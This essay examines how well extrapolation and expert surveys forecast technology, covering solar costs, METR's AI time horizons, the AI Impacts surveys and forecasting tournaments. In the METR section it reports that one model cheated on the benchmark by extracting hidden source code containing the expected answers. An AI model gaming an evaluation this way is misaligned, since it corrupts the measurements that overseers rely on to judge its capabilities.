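The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. During the 2000s and 2010s, its main scenario repeatedly showed annual additions of solar capacity staying near their latest level or rising slowly. Actual annual additions rose about eightfold between 2010 and 2020. Each new edition started from the higher figure and again projected little growth.

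The Agency replies that its scenarios show what would follow from a given set of policies and are not forecasts. For many years the main scenario included only policies that governments had adopted or announced. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, since such a scenario could not be expected to include later subsidies. However, anyone who took the main scenario as the most likely future was wrong in the same direction year after year. These misses count as a single error because they all came from one mistaken assumption.

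Other modellers made a similar mistake about costs. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Many energy models had assumed a minimum price for solar power, or a limit on how fast it could spread.

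Nagy and colleagues had fitted Moore's law to the cost of solar electricity up to 2009. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies a fall of roughly 10% a year. If a solar system cost 100 dollars in 2010, the average projection from the detailed models would have put it at 77 dollars in 2020, and the lowest at more than 54. The extrapolation gives about 35 dollars, and the actual figure was about 20. The comparison is rough because electricity and equipment costs differ, but the simple formula came much closer than the detailed models, though it also underestimated the fall.

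Way and colleagues then applied Wright's law, with error ranges, to the main clean-energy technologies. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping them.

### METR's time horizons

AI ability has no natural unit like dollars per watt, so anyone extrapolating it must first choose a measure. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

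The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the 228 tasks lack a usable measurement, so METR relies on an expert's figure. An AI system then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits the curve

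log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human working time, and α and β are numbers fitted for each system. The chance is 50% when t = 2^(α/β), which is the time horizon. If α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and the system should complete about 35% of tasks that are twice as long.

A system with a two-hour horizon can be more likely to complete some two-hour tasks than others, and the horizon does not measure how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original set of tasks. It always completed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

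Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that the straight line they fitted to the logarithm of the horizon explained 98% of its variation, but disputes that the growth is exponential. The early part of an S-curve would fit almost as well, so the close fit does not settle the dispute.

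By 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the leading systems precisely. METR's 95% range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Cheating made the result for GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. METR (2026) found that this model often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

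METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

### The long trend and the recent one

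In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three overlapping periods. The table uses them to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 40 hours (a working week) to 2,000 hours (a working year) on each trend.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projection for September 2026 | From 40 to 2,000 hours |
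|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 15 hours | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 26 hours | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 55 hours | 1.4 years |

GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, and its result of a working week lies between the projections of the two faster trends. This favours the recent data but doesn't rule out the long trend, because METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 extends to about 12 hours, and from there even the slowest trend would reach 35 hours by September. The two results are also hard to compare because the tasks changed.

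In early 2025 a forecaster had little basis for choosing between the trends. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs, which would have favoured the seven-month doubling. But a researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), preferred to start the trend in 2024 because people's times on very short tasks are hard to measure accurately.

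In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd says that many of his early-2025 forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and that they underestimated progress because the faster trend continued. Most members of a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025 expected the 80% time horizon, a stricter version of the measure, to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April 2026.

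Whether the faster trend will last depends on its cause. The gains from a one-off shift of computing power into a new training method would eventually run out, while help from AI in research could sustain or increase the pace. The size of the acceleration also depends on the period chosen for comparison. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check METR's findings.

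Measuring tasks by human time may also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading systems covered most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. This can't explain the growth since, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

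### From test tasks to real work

A trend in test results may not carry over to ordinary work, where instructions are vague and results can't be checked automatically. Ramez Naam makes this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculates that the 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete successfully 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have under the test trend or the AI 2027 scenario, which used time horizons as an input.

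OpenAI's own figures support the first part of his argument better than the second. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. The task length at a 23% success rate therefore at least doubled in seven months, which is no slower than METR's original trend. Performance on real work is far below the test results, but estimates of how fast it is rising depend on which success rate and which months a forecaster uses.

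### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Extrapolation also requires an existing trend. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does to some degree but argues that it underrates progress on everything else. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table did not mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. A forecast of improvements in the abilities it listed would have missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

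Erdil sees the same error in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of work that current language models could affect, assumed that automating it would be profitable in 23% of cases, and applied a modest cost saving to the resulting 4.6% of all work. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for a technology that is today's AI "but better", and far too low for one that will acquire new abilities.

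The scale used to measure progress can also lead to an underestimate. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and projected that rate forward. If the answer is 5%, the remaining 95% takes another 380 years. But suppose that computing power grew a thousandfold in those first twenty years. Continuing at the same rate would then require nineteen more thousandfold increases, a factor of 10⁵⁷, which is more computing power than anyone could ever build. Either progress will stop or the last 95% will need far less than nineteen times the effort of the first 5%.

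For abilities with no trend to extrapolate, Erdil starts from the human brain. He estimates that AI developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match it, so they still need an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and developers may have used up to 10³⁰ so far. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere between those figures on a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold increase in operations by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen factors of ten between them. That gives a 20% chance of success, which he halves to 10% because the model may be wrong.

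Erdil is right that extrapolation misses new abilities, but nobody can test his alternative by hindcasting, the way Farmer and Lafond tested their method. The 20% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. Moravec's failed prediction of 2010 was also based on reasoning about computing power.

METR's November tests included tasks of this kind. AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A score of zero has no growth rate, so either a rapid rise or decades of failure could follow.

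### How long a break takes to show

Extrapolation works best on quantities that change slowly and are well measured. Based on Farmer and Lafond's figures, a ten-year forecast of the cost of American milk should be within about 14% of the actual cost 95% of the time. For DNA sequencing, whose cost fell quickly and erratically, the same formula gives a 95% range from about 1/1,200 of the forecast to 1,200 times it. Among the technologies they studied, those that improved faster generally had larger shocks. A quantity that changed fast enough to bring about a singularity would probably be among the hardest to extrapolate.

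Extrapolation cannot predict a break in its own trend, because it uses only past values. It can reveal a break afterwards, but random shocks may hide the break for years. Suppose the logarithm of the price of solar panels began to fall by 0.20 a year instead of 0.10. After n years, it would be 0.10·n below the old trend, while independent shocks alone would typically have moved it by 0.15·√n. The difference would take nine years to reach two standard errors, and longer if the shocks were correlated.

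A break in AI time horizons should show sooner because they grow so fast. After one year, the trend since 2024 is nearly five times as high as the trend since 2019, while METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. A forecaster could therefore notice the change within about a year if the test still had enough hard tasks.

Farmer and Lafond matched their error ranges to real forecast errors, so the ranges allow for breaks like those in their historical data. But because none of their 53 technologies took over the research that improved it, the ranges cannot show how likely a runaway of the kind Good described is.

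## Surveys of experts and what a consensus measures

Error ranges based on past technologies leave out any event that those technologies never went through. Experts who give a date can allow for such an event, such as a runaway, a stall or a war. Surveys also reach people who would never have announced a date and so are missing from Armstrong and Sotala's collection.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an early survey of this kind in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such machines an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than thirty years after that.

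### Four rounds of one survey

The research group AI Impacts has since sent its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to authors at leading AI conferences four times. The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions ask what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table gives the year by which the respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each.

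| Round | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who ran the 2023 round, give the fullest account of the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts did not publish the figures for December 2024 until September 2026; the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports them. The newest report gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which moved by a year because of small changes in data cleaning. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

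Over the eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are time that passed, and the other 19 are there because the expected date moved earlier. Thirteen of those 19 years came between the second and third rounds, a fourteen-month period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for narrower abilities changed much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both of those rounds, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

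Respondents were badly wrong about mathematics. In 2023 they thought AI would take until 2050 to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. By December 2024 the date had moved later, to about 2054 according to Todd, while the date for HLMI had moved earlier. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the proof produced with AI came in November 2026. Todd thinks AI had already solved another in September, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

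The dates for HLMI and for the Millennium problems are also hard to reconcile. Machines that do every task better than human workers would presumably be the best mathematicians, yet respondents expected a proof of a Millennium problem to come twelve years after HLMI. They probably answered each question without comparing the dates, and different random subsets of them answered each one. The gap is still logically possible, because human mathematicians had failed at most of these problems too.

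### How the answers become one date

No respondent has to believe in the consensus date, because AI Impacts calculates it in several steps. Each respondent first gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to the three points, which gives that person's probability for every year. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Finally, AI Impacts averages all the curves:

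F̄(t) = (1/n)·Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i assigns to the event happening by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. F̄(t) is also the probability someone would hold after picking one respondent at random and adopting that person's view.

Averaging the probabilities works much better than averaging the dates, because some respondents answer "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. In the raw 2023 data, the average estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

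In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found problems with the curves fitted to them. Each curve had only two adjustable numbers, so it usually couldn't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly, the group result barely changed.

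Two of his other changes moved it a great deal. He gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight in a single forecast, because he regards the two questions as nearly the same, and he used the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
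| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts full automation of labor at 2110, six years earlier than the published date. The combined date of 2073 does not correct the famous 2047, because half of its weight comes from people who were thinking about occupations. He also has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He more firmly recommends replacing the single year with the statement that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

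The table also shows why the FAOL date changes so much between rounds. The average curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, and another 733 to reach 80%. It is so flat near the middle that if everyone raised their probabilities by five points, the date would be a decade or more earlier.

### What a median can hide

Suppose that a hundred experts fall into three camps.

| Experts | Chance of the event by 2035 | Year by which they see a 50% chance |
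|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 2080 |
| 15 | 20% | 2050 |
| 25 | 90% | 2030 |

The median expert gives the event a 5% chance by 2035 and names 2080 as its date. Both figures would be the same if the 25 experts who expect it sooner had agreed with the majority, so a newspaper that reported only the median would omit the views of a quarter of the field. The mean probability, 28.5%, reflects the minority's views, but almost nobody in the group gives a probability close to it.

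A median can also move abruptly when opinion changes steadily. If each year ten members of the majority join the group expecting an earlier date, the median date goes from 2080 to 2065, then to 2050, then to 2030. A reader who saw only those dates would think opinion had shifted suddenly, but the mean probability for 2035 rises by 8.5 percentage points every year.

Opinion in the real survey was about as divided. Adamczewski reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. AI Impacts draws a narrow band around its average curve, but the band shows only the uncertainty in that average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

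The December 2024 answers on the danger of AI are similarly spread out. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or extreme disempowerment, while a quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

By late 2026 some researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had written AI papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the respondents, 22% said that it existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The sample is small, but a consensus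 date for AGI means little when about a fifth of the experts think it has already arrived.

### The effect of wording

Question wording is the best-measured source of distortion, because AI Impacts builds an experiment into every round. A random half of the respondents name the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it happens within 10, 20 and 40 years (for most questions, the last period is 50 years). In 2023, the median respondent in the first half gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. In the second half, the median probability was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Curves fitted to the answers reach a 50% chance at 17 years for the first half and 34 years for the second.

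The same thing happened with single occupations. When people were given years and asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who were given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% named an earlier date for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published date is partly a compromise between them.

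The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger, but its cause is less certain. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the dates should nearly coincide. But only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that will be among the last to be automated. Respondents may therefore already be thinking about obstacles. Some may also overlook the instruction to ignore adoption. Testing these explanations would require varying one difference between the questions at a time.

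The wording of a question can have a far larger effect when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament project, in which graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

AI Impacts keeps its wording almost unchanged, so framing can't explain the revisions between rounds. But framing does affect which forecast the public hears. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI result, one gave both HLMI and FAOL, and none gave FAOL alone. The well-known consensus of 2047 is the HLMI result, the earlier of the two, which other writers chose to emphasize.

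### Who answers

A response rate of 10 or 15% is a problem only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this. The 2023 invitation said the topic was the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and offered $50 for a reply. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people quit out of annoyance. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how far campaigners could have swayed the result.

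The remaining bias that AI Impacts could measure makes the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) slightly too late. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, and they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply.

The shortage of researchers from leading AI companies is harder to correct for. The survey draws its names from six conferences and journals, and these companies have been publishing less and less in them, so AI Impacts thinks their researchers are underrepresented. These researchers know about systems that outsiders have not seen, so leaving them out matters more than leaving out the same number of other researchers.

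*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of surveyed Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Adding more company researchers to expert surveys would therefore probably make the consensus date earlier, but the size of the shift is unknown because the comparison is with the public, not with academic researchers. Anthropic's staff also chose to work there and profit if AI succeeds, so some of the gap may reflect hope as well as knowledge.

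### Colleagues, reputation and narrow expertise

The idea that experts copy one another is mostly conjecture. A researcher who has never thought hard about dates may repeat what colleagues say, which would make the group look better informed than it is. The answers are too spread out for everyone to have copied the same source, but copying within smaller groups could still leave a wide overall spread. It could also explain the two clusters in the FAOL answers, though respondents interpreting the question in two different ways would explain them equally well.

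Respondents could also have anchored on earlier rounds of the survey, since the invitations linked to them. AI Impacts could measure this by showing the previous round's forecast date to a random half of the sample. AI Impacts has also asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", which suggests that many do not realise how divided their field is.

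Concern for reputation could push experts' forecasts earlier or later. An academic who predicts human-level AI in five years may look like a crank, while the same prediction from the head of an AI company attracts investors. The survey promises anonymity, which should reduce the academic's worry but can't remove habits of caution formed in public. Anonymous answers alone can't show how much of that caution remains, so comparing them with the same people's signed forecasts would be more informative.

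There is good evidence that expertise in a subject does not guarantee accurate forecasts about it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He typically asked them for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts did worse than simple extrapolation or assigning each outcome a probability of one third. They did better than undergraduates who worked from short briefings.

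Specialists did no better in their own field than well-read experts from other fields. Style of thought mattered more than specialty. Experts who applied one big theory to everything did worst, especially on long-range questions within their own specialty, while those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves did better. Luu noticed a similar difference between futurists and good forecasters of technology.

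Tetlock's finding applies to AI researchers only by analogy. Unlike political commentators, they are forecasting the results of their own work, and a chip designer or programmer may know about an advance before anyone else. But most AI researchers specialise in a small part of the field, and the date of HLMI also depends on investment, energy and politics.

When AI Impacts asked respondents in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. This may reflect respondents' narrow expertise, since people know the difficulties of their own work in detail and those of other jobs only roughly. They may still be right, because fully automating an occupation requires much more than solving its hardest problems.

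### Revisions that keep going one way

The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier in every new round, which could mean that researchers update too slowly. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2040, and is sure of saying 40% next year, already has reason to say 40% today. Upward and downward revisions should therefore roughly balance over time. A long run in one direction suggests that forecasters underreact to each piece of news and catch up later.

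The test is slightly stricter for dates, because each year that passes without the event rules out the earliest ones, which by itself pushes the median later. The median moves earlier only if other revisions more than offset this shift.

Three revisions are still very few. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would move earlier one time in eight, and all three would agree in direction one time in four. With six revisions, the probability that all would agree by chance would fall to about 3%. The first revision was only a year, about the same as the effect of data cleaning. The FAOL date moved later by 26 years before it moved earlier, and the Millennium date moved later after 2023.

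The large revision of 2023 could also have been a proper response to surprising news. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how far people should have moved. Tetlock measured this by asking experts in advance how much a given outcome would change their beliefs. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds by less than they had said they would, and often explained that they had been almost right or merely early. This is good evidence that experts in general update slowly, but AI Impacts has not run the same test. It also draws a new sample each time, so it can't follow individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* can, because it uses a panel.

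If the consensus really is slow, readers can improve on it by moving the date further in the direction of recent revisions. The most recent answers were 21 months old on publication, so some correction is needed anyway. (Yudkowsky argues that experts will agree only when it is too late to help.)

### What researchers and economists expect to follow

AI Impacts also asked AI researchers about Good's intelligence explosion, in particular how likely it is that, once AI does nearly all research, the feedback loop will make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median estimates of the chance of explosive progress also stayed the same, at 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty, even though the median forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the three rounds. Researchers may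 have seen nothing in those years that bore on the speed of a takeoff, or they may have been choosing familiar round numbers.

Economists expect much less growth from AI. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey, led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast American economic growth under three scenarios for AI up to 2030. Every group expected essentially no acceleration if AI progress was slow, and a rise in growth of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points if it was moderate. If progress was rapid, towards something like artificial general intelligence, only the specialists from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

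Whether 4% is modest depends on the comparison. Klement concludes that AI's economic effect will be "moderate at best". Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, a news item on what is evidently the same study, wrote that the fastest scenarios could bring growth not seen since the Second World War. After twenty years, an economy growing by 4% a year is nearly 50% larger than it would have been at 2%. But 4% is still far below the growth expected on the way to a singularity, since Roodman's fitted curve already implied almost 7% for the world in 2020.

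The economists' forecast is therefore inconsistent with an economic explosion, even if AI advances quickly. It conflicts less directly with the AI researchers' answers, because science can speed up for years before factories, hospitals and laws adapt, and the researchers' 80% refers to thirty years after HLMI. Both groups also have limited knowledge, since the economists have only observed growth that depended on human workers and the researchers have no special knowledge of how inventions turn into output. Klement suspects that the AI experts' higher growth forecasts are partly a sales pitch, but the survey does not measure motives.

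### Why averaging still helps

A divided group of experts can still produce a useful forecast, because averaging cancels some of their errors. For a probability, the gain is exact:

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here pᵢ is each expert's probability, p̄ is their mean, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The left side is the Brier score of the mean forecast, which equals the experts' average Brier score minus a term for their disagreement. Unless the experts all agree, the mean forecast therefore scores better than they do on average.

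The hundred experts in three camps gave a mean probability of 28.5% for 2035. If the event happens by then, the mean forecast scores 0.51 and the experts' individual scores average 0.64. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.08 and 0.21. The mean forecast's score is 0.13 lower, and therefore better, in both cases, although it never beats the score of the camp that turns out to be right. Nobody knows in advance which camp that will be, and Tetlock's results are a warning against choosing the most confident one.

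Averaging can't remove an error that the experts share. Suppose each expert's date has a typical error of σ years and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n experts is then

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors in 1,580 experts' forecasts were independent, with a standard deviation of 20 years, the standard error of their average forecast would be about six months. A correlation of only 0.25 between the experts' errors would raise it to about ten years, and surveying ten times as many experts would not noticeably reduce it. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

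Some experts, however, were far less surprised by AI's mathematical results in 2026 than the consensus date implies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Giving the first group more weight would require a record of how accurate its members had been on earlier questions. AI Impacts cannot supply one, because its respondents are anonymous and most of its questions are still open.

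## Forecasts scored against what happened

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers fix the wording and closing date of each question, collect probabilities from forecasters and compare them with the outcome. Researchers have run four such tournaments on AI since 2021. Most of the settled questions closed within three years and many concerned test scores, so the results provide little direct evidence about a singularity. However, they can show whether forecasters tend to expect too much or too little change.

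### A jump on the day of the deadline

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems. He recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

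When the forecasts were made, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the score had reached 50.3% by June 2022. Progress was also faster than expected on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and somewhat faster on a video benchmark. It was slower than expected on recognising pictures altered to fool the system.

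The jump on MATH came from a single result, published on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' main mistake was assigning almost no probability to a jump of this size.

Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU, but was 90% sure he would have missed badly on MATH even without it. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast made with different software. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

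Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and did much better. A year later the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. The combined forecast of users of the website Metaculus was slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, also checked his published reasoning. He had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that newer models would learn from more data. This record covers only two questions, but it shows that a forecaster could adjust to the new pace within a year.

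### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants worked in teams and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

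The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the results concerned AI: scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

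These averages overstate the forecasters' errors. For a test score, the probability is presumably the chance of a result at least as high as the real one, and a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given that 50%. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was therefore only slightly low. The Olympiad question asked for a year, so it could be settled by 2025 only because the event came early. Without that question, the averages rise to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, which still suggests that both groups underestimated progress, especially the superforecasters.

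Some superforecasters started with outdated information. Steinhardt found that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th-percentile forecast for AI performance on the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, barely above the record AI set during that stage. They later raised the forecast. The AI experts may simply have learned of the record sooner.

The same participants expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. These errors are evidence against a general tendency to underestimate growing technologies. They more closely resemble the pattern in the older forecasts, which were too optimistic in most fields but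 not in computing.

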